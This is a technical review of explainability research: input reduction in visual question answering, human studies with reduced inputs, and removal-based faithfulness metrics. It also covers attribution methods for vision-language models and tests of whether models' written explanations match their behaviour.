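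When the second sentence did follow from the first, workers scored below the 33 percent expected from guessing randomly among three labels, so the fragments must have pushed them toward the other two. "Neutral" is a natural choice for someone who can't make sense of a fragment, which may be why accuracy on neutral pairs hardly fell. If so, the 52.66 percent is a poor measure of understanding.

### Reduced questions against random deletions

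Any question cut to two words is hard to answer, so low accuracy doesn't show that input reduction keeps the wrong words. In the second experiment, Feng and colleagues deleted random words from each original until it was as short as the reduced version. They showed workers the original with both short versions and asked which short version they preferred. Workers chose the reduced version 53.70 percent of the time in reading comprehension, 42.31, 50.64 and 49.87 percent in the three entailment classes (in the order of the table), and 61.60 percent in VQA. Feng and colleagues describe the choice as "almost fifty-fifty" and conclude that the reduced examples appear almost random to people.

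For VQA, this conclusion is too strong. The paper gives neither the number of workers nor the number of choices they made, so any estimate of the sampling error needs assumptions. Suppose that each of the 200 pairs produced one independent choice and that people had no real preference. The standard error of the share is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The observed share is 11.6 percentage points above one half, or 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in a thousand experiments. After correcting for the five comparisons, the probability is about one in 200. The 95 percent interval for the true share is roughly 55 to 68 percent.

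The assumption of one choice per pair can't be exactly right, since 61.60 percent of 200 is 123.2, which is not a whole number of choices. If several workers judged each pair, the true error is probably smaller, though not in proportion to the number of workers, because people looking at the same pair tend to agree. If a few workers with strong habits made most of the choices, the error could be larger. A little over 70 independent choices would make 61.60 percent significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a real preference is likely. Feng and colleagues treat a nearly identical VQA figure, 61.88 percent after retraining the network, as a preference.

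The description fits the other tasks better. The reading-comprehension figure is about one standard error from 50 percent. The entailment figure, 42.31 percent, is 2.2 standard errors below 50 percent if the entailment class had 200 pairs, but only 1.3 below if the 200 pairs were split evenly among the three classes.

Workers' preference for reduced VQA questions over randomly shortened ones is still modest. If they saw a real advantage in some share *s* of the pairs and chose at random in the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.616, which makes *s* about 23 percent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the two short versions must sometimes have been identical, unless the researchers removed such pairs. When a five-word question is reduced to one word, for example, random deletion leaves the same word one time in five. Reduced VQA questions therefore usually look little better than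 random ones, but not always.

People can also prefer a reduced question without understanding it. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer the randomly shortened questions, so there is no baseline for comparing the 40.60 percent with how well people would do given the photograph and two or three arbitrary words.

### What 40.60 percent measures

Agrawal and colleagues, who built the dataset, reported scores that serve as rough baselines. They calculated that answering "yes" to every question would score 29.66 percent. People who read the full question without seeing the image scored 40.81 percent, and people who had both scored 83.30 percent. Workers who had the image and a fragment of the question therefore did about as well as people who had the whole question but no image. The samples differ and the near-exact match is a coincidence, but the comparison shows that someone who is largely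 guessing can score 40 percent.

Guessing probably worked better in Feng and colleagues' sample than in the full dataset, because networks of the time were best at yes/no questions. These make up about 38 percent of the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues' best network answered 80.50 percent of them correctly, compared with 57.75 percent of all questions. Yes/no questions therefore make up about 0.38 × 80.50 / 57.75, or 53 percent, of the questions that such a network answers correctly. Feng and colleagues used a different network, but the answer is "yes" or "no" in five of the ten VQA examples in their appendix.

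If workers had recognized every yes/no question and flipped a coin for each, they would have scored about 27 of their 40.60 points without understanding anything more. To get the rest, they would have needed to answer only about 30 percent of the other questions correctly. But many fragments don't show that the question calls for a yes or no. Someone who sees "batteries" might well answer "two". If workers missed yes/no questions this way, more of their score came from understanding, so the 40.60 percent can't be converted into a share of questions that people understood.

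Feng and colleagues scored the workers against the correct answer, which for these 200 questions was also the network's answer. The score is therefore also the rate at which people's answers agreed with the network's. It doesn't measure how well they could predict the network, because they were trying to answer the question. Someone asked to predict a network's reply to "flower?" might say "yellow", reasoning that many questions about flowers concern color. The sample also excluded every question the network got wrong, so it is unknown whether the reduced versions of those questions are easier or harder to understand.

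Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether the network's confident answers to reduced questions were justified, and the experiment settles that. By human standards most were not, since people given the same words and picture usually couldn't find the answer. But the experiment is an incomplete test of explanations, because nobody told the workers that the network had kept its answer or asked them what they could conclude about the network from that. The 40.60 percent measures how well a fragment works as a question, and a fragment that fails as a question might still be informative about the model.

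### Short extracts from movie reviews

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, had people judge movie reviews from short extracts, some selected by a model and others chosen at random. The random extracts provided a baseline that the VQA study lacked. A rationale is the part of a text meant to account for a model's output, and researchers had often assumed that shorter rationales are easier to understand.

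Their model, LimitedInk, has two parts. One selects a fixed share of the words in a review, and the other decides from those words alone whether the review is positive or negative. The researchers trained versions that selected 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the text. For each of 100 reviews that the model had labeled correctly, they made two extracts at every length, one selected by the model and one at random. The random extracts matched the model's in the number of words and, on average, in the number of separate pieces. Ellipses of random length replaced the missing text, so readers couldn't tell how long the review was.

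Workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. The researchers divided them into groups so that nobody saw the same review twice. The 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews, one at each length, or about 585 judgments per length for each kind of extract.

When people saw only 10 percent of the text, their accuracy was 0.61 with the model's extracts and 0.63 with random ones. The difference has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so it gives no reason to think that the random extracts were better, but the model's shortest extracts gave people no detectable advantage over random text. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at this length (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right.

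The advantage appears with longer extracts. These are the F1 scores for negative reviews, which here combine the share of "negative" guesses that were right with the share of negative reviews that people identified:

| Share of the text shown | Selected by the model | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

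Shen and colleagues conclude that people's understanding starts to level off at around 40 percent of the text, while most earlier work on these reviews had extracted 10 to 30 percent. The leveling off is less clear for positive reviews, where the score still rose from 0.81 to 0.85 between 40 and 50 percent. The experiment used only one dataset and one extraction model.

VQA also needs a random baseline, but the percentages for movie reviews don't carry over to it. Most VQA questions have four to ten words, so an average reduced question of 2.30 words keeps between 23 and 58 percent of the original. Readers of movie reviews did fairly well in that range, but they had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would score about 0.50.

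The missing words also play a different role in reviews and questions. A person reading part of a movie review always knows the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the movie, and lacks only some of the evidence. Given a photograph and the word "flower?", a person has all the visual evidence but doesn't know what to look for. Reviews often repeat their verdict, so losing one sentence may do little harm, but losing "color" from a question changes what would count as an answer. Shen and colleagues also trained their model to classify reviews from extracts and to favor unbroken phrases, whereas the VQA network was trained only on complete questions, and input reduction can leave words from anywhere in the sentence.

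### Images with most of the picture missing

No later study seems to have repeated the human experiment with shortened VQA questions. Several have hidden parts of images instead, using networks that name the main object in a picture.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) report the closest counterpart in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss reduced a network's confidence the least, much as input reduction deletes words. Four people then tried to classify 100 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with 5, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels left. With 5 percent left, they were right 19.2 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and roughly 94 percent for people who see the whole picture. The networks were about as accurate on the 5 percent versions as on the full pictures,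 and slightly more confident.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks only on images reduced to 5 percent of their pixels, and these networks did about as well as ones trained on full images. The remaining pixels therefore contain patterns that a network can learn but people can't see, although the selection process may have added some of this information, because it relied on a trained network.

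Current language models can also use text that people struggle to read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) compares university students with Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about ten long texts, which the researchers had compressed into a notation for models. The students' accuracy fell, while Gemini's stayed high. The compression was meant to preserve the content, so the compressed texts may have supported Gemini's answers. A model therefore isn't necessarily guessing when it answers a question that people can't answer from the same input.

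People do much better when they see whole regions of an image. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) uncovered photographs in 15 steps, starting with the parts that an explanation method ranked highest. Players had a minute to name the object from a list of 17 classes and could try more than once. Over 3,836 rounds, they succeeded 75 percent of the time with occlusion (leave-one-out scoring for image patches), 84 and 88 percent with two other methods, and 81 percent with regions that people had chosen. Most rounds revealed no more than about a sixth of the picture.

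The larger pictures and the repeated tries must explain part of the gap between these results and the 19.2 percent for CIFAR-10. But Feng and colleagues were puzzled by the same contrast between scoring the parts once and deleting them repeatedly.

In *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026), 43 participants saw only the image region that one of four methods ranked highest, and could choose only one answer from four classes and "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. Participants identified between 81.6 and 91.7 percent of the objects, depending on the method, and did best with Grad-CAM. When they later compared the four heatmaps next to the full picture, however, they chose Grad-CAM's as the best explanation in only 15.2 percent of trials. They chose the heatmap from MorphoSHAP, the researchers' own method, in 60.1 percent, although they had identified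 slightly fewer objects with that method (89.7 percent).

Neither study showed people random regions of the same size. Given the result with movie reviews, this is a serious gap, because people may be able to name a school bus from almost any large enough piece of it.

Averages like these can also hide how suddenly understanding breaks down. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes how Ullman and colleagues applied a kind of input reduction to human vision, cropping or coarsening a photograph step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. Recognition dropped sharply once they reduced the smallest recognizable piece any further. Reduced questions may have a similar breaking point, and many of those that workers failed to answer might have made sense with one more word. Feng and colleagues tested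 people only on the full question and on the shortest version.

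## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

A reduced question that makes no sense to people may still accurately show what the network used. To check this, an experimenter can run the network on only the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, and then on everything except those parts. Input reduction performs only the first test and never runs the network on just the words it removed.

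### Keeping the marked words and removing them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave each check a score. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each correct label. Let x be the full input, r the part that an explanation marks, and f(y | x) the probability of the model's original answer y. Then

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

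comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

Both scores measure how much confidence the model loses, so their names can be misleading. A good explanation has a *low* sufficiency score, because the model should stay confident when it sees only the marked part, and a *high* comprehensiveness score, because the model should lose confidence without that part. A negative score means that the model became more confident when part of the input was removed.

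Suppose an explanation claims that the word "flower" led a network to answer "yellow" to "What color is the flower?" Two networks might respond as follows when words are removed from the question and the photograph stays the same. The figures are invented, but the first two rows are close to figures Feng and colleagues published for their network.

| What the network reads | Network A | Network B |
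|---|---|---|
| what color is the flower | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| flower | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| what color is the | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| **Sufficiency of "flower"** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Comprehensiveness of "flower"** | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The explanation is right about network A, which loses most of its confidence when the word "flower" is removed. Network B answers "yellow" with or without the word, perhaps because it outputs the main color of any picture. Input reduction could still shorten the question to "flower" for both networks, because it tests only sufficiency, and tests it loosely by ignoring confidence. Even so, the reduced VQA questions had an average sufficiency score just below zero.

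A heatmap scores every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as marked. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent and averaged the results. That works for long documents, but in a five-word question four of those five cuts come to one word or less. They also scored random heatmaps for comparison, and some real ones did no better. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, they compared attention with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered inputs. Attention matched the passages that people had marked better than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208), but its comprehensiveness was only 0.036, barely above the 0.029 of random scores, while LIME reached 0.213. By this measure, attention was less faithful than LIME even though it was more plausible. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is still an open question.

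### Relevant and irrelevant objects

Reich and colleagues applied both checks to the images in VQA and required an answer to pass both. They used GQA, a dataset whose annotations list the objects that a person would need to answer each question. An object detector turns each image into a list of about 91 objects, and the VQA model answers the question three times: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones (about five) and with only the irrelevant ones (about 62). Detected objects that overlap a relevant one without matching it well go into neither set. If a with a subscript is the model's answer in each run, an answer counts as grounded when

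a(all) = a(relevant) and a(all) ≠ a(irrelevant)

Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG) tests a model on each question with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant objects, and with only the irrelevant ones. The metric is the share of questions for which the model keeps its original answer when given only the relevant objects and changes it when given only the irrelevant ones. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer in all three runs, so it fails only the condition with irrelevant objects.

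The formula doesn't mention the correct answer, so a grounded answer can be wrong. A model may look at the right person and say "boy" where the dataset has "man". Grounding and correctness together give four outcomes, shown here as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Grounded, correct | Grounded, wrong | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, wrong | Total grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 15.4 | 7.2 | 43.8 | 33.6 | 22.6 |
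| UpDn | 15.8 | 9.7 | 42.2 | 32.3 | 25.4 |
| UpDn with HINT | 16.3 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| MCAN | 20.2 | 6.2 | 45.6 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| OSCAR+ | 20.4 | 6.0 | 49.6 | 24.1 | 26.4 |
| MMN | 21.9 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 25.9 | 27.8 |
| DFOL | 20.2 | 10.0 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 30.2 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 20.4 | 12.2 | 39.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| VLR | 24.6 | 11.7 | 32.8 | 30.9 | 36.2 |

(The paper prints a total of 28.2 for MMN, but its two parts add up to 27.8.)

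MAC and UpDn are attention networks, while MCAN, OSCAR+ and MMN are transformers. DFOL and VLR turn the question into a series of explicit operations on the objects. HINT and VisFIS are methods for training UpDn to rely more on the annotated objects. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) also trains the network to make uncertain predictions when it is given only uninformative parts of the input.

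OSCAR+ gave the most correct answers, but 71 percent of them were ungrounded. It was still right 50 percent of the time when it was given only irrelevant objects. Even VLR, the best-grounded model, got most of its correct answers without meeting both conditions. The object detector also strongly affects grounding. OSCAR+ used a different detector from the other models, and when Reich and colleagues gave UpDn OSCAR+'s detector, UpDn's grounded share rose from 25.4 to 33.2 percent, well above that of OSCAR+.

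The condition about irrelevant objects greatly lowers the share of answers that count as grounded. On GQA-101k, a version of the dataset made for testing models on unfamiliar answer patterns, UpDn's grounded share was 17.5 percent. When Reich and colleagues dropped that condition and required only that the answer stay the same with the relevant objects alone, the share rose to 77.6 percent. So for roughly 60 percent of questions, UpDn gave the same answer with only the relevant objects as with only the irrelevant ones. Under a sufficiency test alone, the relevant objects would seem to explain all these answers.

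The original scores show the same pattern. Many UpDn answers lost less than one percentage point of confidence when the model saw only the relevant objects, but also lost less than 20 points when it saw only the irrelevant ones. Averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately over a dataset hides the fact that the same answers pass one check and fail the other. A small drop in confidence also doesn't guarantee that the answer stayed the same. Some answers changed after losing less than one point because another answer with nearly the same confidence then scored higher.

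An answer can count as ungrounded even when the model used a relevant object. Reich and colleagues mention questions about a soccer player's jersey where the annotation lists only one player. A model that reads the color from a teammate's shirt fails the test, even though the shirts have the same color, because the teammates count as irrelevant. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) also found that the scores depend on how researchers match detected objects with the annotations, and that matching by meaning gives more precise measurements. Still, the grounded share seems to be a meaningful measure. On the GQA-101k test questions with unfamiliar answer patterns, UpDn gave 0.77 correct answers for each wrong one when its answers were grounded and 0.43 when they weren't.

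### From a surviving answer to an explanation

When input reduction ends with "flower", it is tempting to conclude that this word explains the answer "yellow". Written out, the argument is:

1. The network gives the same answer to "flower" as to the full question.
2. It handles the single word in the same way as it handles that word inside a full question.
3. The cut removed the information in the other words and added none.
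4. No other part of the question would have been enough for the same answer.
5. So the word "flower" explains the answer.

The procedure's stopping rule guarantees step 1, but steps 2 to 4 are assumptions, and each can fail. Many people also take for granted that the network has sensible reasons for its answers, so they conclude that the method must be wrong when it picks "flower", a silly reason for answering "yellow".

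### Inputs unlike the training data

A one-word question lies outside the flower network's training data. A common objection to removal tests is that performance could drop either because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. For a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing part of the input caused the drop. A network that coped better because it had seen such inputs in training would be a different network.

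Their own objection is that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the scores also depend on the model's random initial weights and other training settings. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgment, someone replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model rates "great" as positive with probability 0.95. If it happens to rate the mask at 0.90, "great" gets an importance of 0.05. With different starting weights, it might rate the mask at 0.20, and "great" would get 0.75, even though the model could have learned the same thing about "great" in both cases.

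Experiments on image classifiers provide some evidence that a network's random starting weights matter. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Carter and colleagues, one network classified 94.8 percent of the images correctly from the 5 percent of pixels it relied on most. A second network with the same design but different starting weights classified only 25.8 percent correctly from the same pixels. This suggests that the pixels were sufficient for reasons largely specific to the first network, and that they reveal little about what networks in general would learn from the data. They could still be a true account of how the first network classifies images.

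To make cut inputs resemble the training data, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training example with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets, but raised accuracy on cut inputs by up to 22.9 points.

Training on cut inputs also changed the explanation scores. One of Hase and colleagues' methods tries many random subsets of words and keeps the one that scores best. On SNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, the subsets it found for ordinary models had an average sufficiency score of −1.54 points, which looks perfect. For models trained on cut inputs, the best subsets scored 15.38. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that pushes confidence to one extreme or the other. Since input reduction also searches for words that preserve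 an answer, some of its very short questions may have the same cause.

The size of the effect varies. On the other datasets, random search's sufficiency scores changed little, though comprehensiveness fell on all of them, by up to 24 points. Training on cut inputs also produces a new model, and its behavior can't establish what the original model was doing. Someone who has to explain a system already in use may not be able to retrain it.

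Other results suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5 percent of the pixels, their networks scored about 10 percent, no better than guessing. The networks classified other, equally sparse images almost perfectly, so it mattered which pixels remained. In Reich and colleagues' tests, UpDn was about as accurate with only the relevant objects (58.5 percent) as with all of them (58.0 percent), so the shorter list doesn't seem to have hurt its performance. Cutting a question to one word is more extreme, and nobody seems to have retrained the flower network on short questions with their original answers to see whether its questions can still be reduced to a word or two.

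### What goes in place of the missing part

A test can delete words from a sentence, but an image has to keep its shape, so the test must replace any pixels it removes, and the new pixels can also affect the network's answer. If a gray square covers a yellow flower and the network answers "gray" when asked the flower's color, the drop in its confidence in "yellow" comes partly from the square, not just from the loss of the flower.

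A version of this problem also occurs with text. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the models' accuracy. They deleted the words, replaced them with the mask symbol, replaced them with zeros, blocked the model's attention to them, or averaged predictions over likely substitutes. Using the mask symbol and blocking attention lowered accuracy the least. On sentences from movie reviews, zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask symbol did. The differences almost vanished after the models were trained on inputs with words removed.

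Carter and colleagues successfully trained new networks on the surviving pixels alone, which was good evidence against the claim that those pixels only exploited a network's overconfidence. But retraining has its own problem. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, whatever the values of the missing pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the mechanism. If every missing pixel gets the same fixed value, a retrained network can learn which outlines of the removed area go with which class.

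This could apply to Carter and colleagues' images, because a trained network chose which pixels to keep in order to preserve its own prediction, and the pixels kept for airplanes may form different patterns from those kept for frogs. New networks trained on random pixels reached only about 50 percent accuracy, but random patterns don't indicate the class. The comparison therefore can't show whether the chosen pixels helped because of their content or because of the pattern they formed. However, the original network had never trained on masked images, so patterns learned in retraining can't explain why it recognized the remaining pixels.

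Rong and colleagues fill each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which hides the outline. They report that different ways of testing heatmaps then agree better, without any retraining. A simpler precaution is to repeat a test with a second filling and see whether the result holds. Reich and colleagues largely avoid the problem in VQA by removing entries from a list of detected objects, which leaves no hole in the picture.

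### More than one sufficient part

Even if removing part of the input leaves no artifacts and the network processes the result normally, the remaining part may be only one of several that would produce the same decision. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) search for these parts one at a time. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of features that keeps the model's output above a threshold when all other features are missing. They then mask that subset and search the rest of the input for another, stopping when the remaining features no longer produce the same decision.

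Each search is like input reduction, except that it masks features until none are left, then restores them in reverse order until the output passes the threshold again. It can therefore find a small sufficient set even if the model's output falls below the threshold during masking and later rises back above it.

In one beer review, they found three separate groups of words, each enough for a neural network to predict a high aroma rating. They also worked out what the method returns for two simple kinds of model. If the output is the highest of several scores, each computed from a different group of features and each above the threshold, the method returns every group separately, since any one is enough. If the output is the lowest of those scores, it returns one set containing all the groups.

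Images often contain several sufficient sets as well. For image classifiers, *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two sets per image when they could not share any patch, and about five when they could share one. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images where a small patch was enough to identify the object, but removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. UpDn showed the same combination of good sufficiency and bad comprehensiveness.

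A low comprehensiveness score can therefore have more than one cause. In the flower example, "flower" would score 0.02 whether network B outputs "yellow" for every question or needs only one of the cues "flower" and "what color".

The sensible solution is to report all the sufficient sets instead of one. Masking all of them together then tests comprehensiveness, and Carter and colleagues prove that this always changes the decision unless the sets cover the entire input. Reporting every set makes the explanation longer and requires more runs of the model, but this is a small burden for a short VQA question. A five-word question has only 31 non-empty subsets of words, so an experimenter could try them all.

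### When the remaining part makes no sense

The parts of the input that remain may look meaningless to people and still accurately reflect what the model uses. Carter and colleagues argue, from work on image classifiers, that if a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful method should output nonsense. Methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations could hide the model's reliance on such patterns.

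Their examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, show what such a problem can look like. One network remained at least 90 percent confident when it saw only the following parts of the picture:

- for "pizza", the edge of the plate and the table behind it
- for "giant panda", some bamboo
- for "traffic light", pixels from the sky

Any person would reject the sky as a reason for answering "traffic light", but the fault is in the network rather than the explanation. The sufficient sets were also smaller for images that the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified than for those they classified correctly. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that relying on such fragments causes errors.

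This defense of strange remainders has limits, because a flawed test can also produce them. If "flower" survived only because the network behaves erratically on one-word questions, the word reflects that quirk rather than the reasoning behind the original answer. A researcher can check for this by using the remainder to predict the network's answers to ordinary questions. If the network answers "yellow" whenever a question about this photograph contains "flower", it should also answer "yellow" to "How many petals does the flower have?" and "Is the flower in a vase?" Both are normal questions, so unfamiliar input can't explain the result. Mudrakarta and colleagues' word swaps follow a similar logic.

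The same logic applies to FPVG, which evaluates a model rather than an explanation. The objects it treats as relevant are the ones a person would expect a good explanation to highlight, and a low score means that such an explanation would often misdescribe the model. When UpDn relies on irrelevant objects, a faithful heatmap should show that.

### Removal tests on vision-language models

Attribution methods for VLMs produce heatmaps, which researchers can test by removing the marked regions. (Sentences don't mark a region to remove, so they need other tests.) *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that treats the VLM as a black box. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. If pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for row i and qⱼ the probability for column j, the cell where they cross gets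 the score

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ × qⱼ

This takes 16 runs for a map of 64 cells, while occlusion, which covers one cell at a time, takes 65. The method also works on closed models that return the probabilities of their first word, and the paper includes maps from GPT-6 Sol.

To test the maps, the researchers covered the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, with gray and asked the model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the question again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the full image. TextVQA's questions are about writing in images.

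| Region removed | Changed answers, TextVQA | Changed answers, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention (best layer) | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Blurring the region instead of graying it gave almost the same TextVQA result, 54.0 percent, so the choice of fill doesn't seem to matter much here. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less certain, because on three larger models it was at most 0.8 points, or about three questions out of 400. AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

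The table measures only whether the model needed the marked region to answer. It didn't need the region for nearly half the TextVQA answers and more than three quarters of the GQA answers. Some of these maps may be wrong, but the rest of the picture may also have contained enough to answer. A further test would show the model only the marked region and ask the original question. The test with bands is similar, but its question is "Is the sign in this band?", and a model could find the sign without having used it to answer the original question.

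*AnswerMap* also compares the maps with where the model points when asked to locate something. The map scored the model's chosen point higher than a random cell 82 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for attention. This shows that two outputs of the same model are consistent about where something is, but not that either one caused an answer. Because of how they are built, the maps can also highlight empty areas. If the object appears in two opposite corners, for example, the maps highlight the two empty corners as well, because their rows and columns both got a "yes".

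An explanation can pass a removal test even when the model's answer is wrong. The researchers asked the model whether certain objects were in a picture and looked at its "yes" answers. Removing the map's region changed 41.0 percent of them when the object was really there and 69.5 percent when the model had hallucinated it. Something in that region evidently prompted many of the hallucinations.

Attention's poor results may depend on the test. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) replaced growing shares of the highest-ranked pixels with an average color and measured how much less probable the answer became. On 1,000 VQA questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, plain attention scored 0.80, second only to their own method's 0.92. A score of 0.92 means the answer's probability typically fell to somewhat over a third of its original value. Their comparison has no random map, so it is hard to say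 how good 0.80 is. They also scored the annotated answers rather than the model's own, which measures what supports the right answer even when the model would have given a different one.

WISH estimates which attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in each layer, would lower a word's score if they had no access to the image, then builds the heatmap from those heads alone. It beat two recent methods in 40 of 48 comparisons across six VLMs and four datasets. But on GLM-4.6V, it scored 1.11 on the VQA questions, while Grad-CAM, a method from 2016, scored 1.32. So the most faithful method for one VLM may not be the best choice for another.

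Attention can also do very well when the model has a component designed to find the relevant region. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that such a component attended to lowered a VLM's accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7 percent.

VLMs that reason at length before answering make all this more expensive, since each step may rely on a different part of the image. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, deal with this by predicting the effect of a removal without performing it. Their system, vStream, divides the image into regions that roughly follow objects. For region k and a piece of generated text, the quantity it estimates is

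Δₖ = log p(text | image) − log p(text | image without region k)

To get the true effects for training, they block the model's attention to the region, so they don't have to replace its pixels. Some information about the region may still get through, because the image encoder has already mixed neighboring parts of the picture. They then train a linear formula, with one weight per attention head, to predict these effects from the attention the model already computes.

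| Method (Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking) | Match with actual removal effects | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| vStream | 0.72 | 0.024 |
| AttnLRP (traces relevance backward) | 0.71 | 2.60 |
| Plain attention | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.010 |

vStream is about as accurate as the best slow method and roughly a hundred times faster. The large gap between it and plain attention suggests that attention contains much of the needed information, but that averaging all the heads equally buries it. The comparison does favor vStream, because Kang and colleagues trained it to predict the results of the same kind of removal that they used to score it, while the other methods had no such training. Any mistake in treating blocked attention as a true removal would therefore carry over into vStream's heatmaps, and this test would not reveal it.

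## Whether the written explanations of vision-language models match their behavior

Testing a written explanation such as "it's yellow because the petals are yellow" requires working out what it implies about the model, for instance that the model's answer would change if the petals were red, and then checking whether it does. Early researchers mostly tried to build systems that wrote better explanations. Tests of how general VLMs explain their own answers are more recent, and three of the most detailed date from 2026.

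### From trained justifications to self-explanations

Park and colleagues trained their explanation writer on human sentences without checking whether those sentences fit what the network had done. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, added such a check. Their VQA network divides a picture into at most 80 objects and answers the question, and a second network writes an explanation from the same object features. Grad-CAM then gives every object two scores, one for its effect on the answer and one for its effect on the probability of the sentence. If **a** and **e** are the two lists of scores, their agreement is

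S = (**a** · **e**) / (|**a**| |**e**|)

The score S is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers removed human explanations that scored below 0.3 from the training data, and also trained the model that writes explanations to increase S directly. In their example, the network recognizes surfing mainly from the surfer, so they remove a human explanation that depends mostly on the waves.

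The average score was 0.38 with randomly chosen training sentences, 0.45 with filtered ones and 0.56 when the writer was also trained to raise S. The last increase is the least surprising, since the training optimized the same quantity that the test measured. The score from a comparison with LIME, which the training did not target, improved less, from 0.60 to 0.71. During filtering, about 30 percent of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects behind the network's answer, although all of them justified correct answers. Either the network had reached those answers differently from the people, or the writer had not learned which words go with which objects. Wu and Mooney mention both possibilities but could not tell them apart.

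Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, set faithfulness aside and studied how convincing generated explanations could become. They gave the language model GPT-2 a question, the correct answer and information from several image-recognition systems, and trained it to justify the answer. No VQA model had produced that answer, so there was no computation for the sentences to be faithful to. Crowd workers then judged 250 VQA examples:

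| Source of the explanation | Supports the answer | Mentions nothing foreign to the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the image | 47.20% | 52.40% |
| Best version with image information | 63.33% | 71.47% |
| Reference explanations | 66.53% | 89.20% |

The reference explanations score low partly because the dataset's creators extracted them automatically from image captions. The best model's explanations were almost as plausible as these references but much less true to the picture. The first row matters more for faithfulness because it shows that workers who could see the picture accepted explanations from a model that never received it almost half the time.

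In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2022) proposed three automatic measures for written explanations. The main one extends Wu and Mooney's score to the words of the question, uses integrated gradients instead of Grad-CAM, and rescales the result so that 0.5 means no relationship. Ambsdorf applied it to a system with separate components for answering and explaining. On the human justifications collected by Park and colleagues, the average score for the image was 0.52. On average, the parts of the image that affected the answer were almost unrelated to those that affected the explanation, though individual scores varied widely.

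Ambsdorf tested the measure by removing inputs from the component that generates explanations. An explainer that gets only the answering component's features should be more faithful than one that gets only the question and answer as text. The scores for the language input followed this pattern on a textual-entailment dataset with images, but reversed it on VQA, where the explainer without the features scored 0.60 and the one that relied on them entirely scored 0.49. The other two measures, adapted from sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not correlate with the first.

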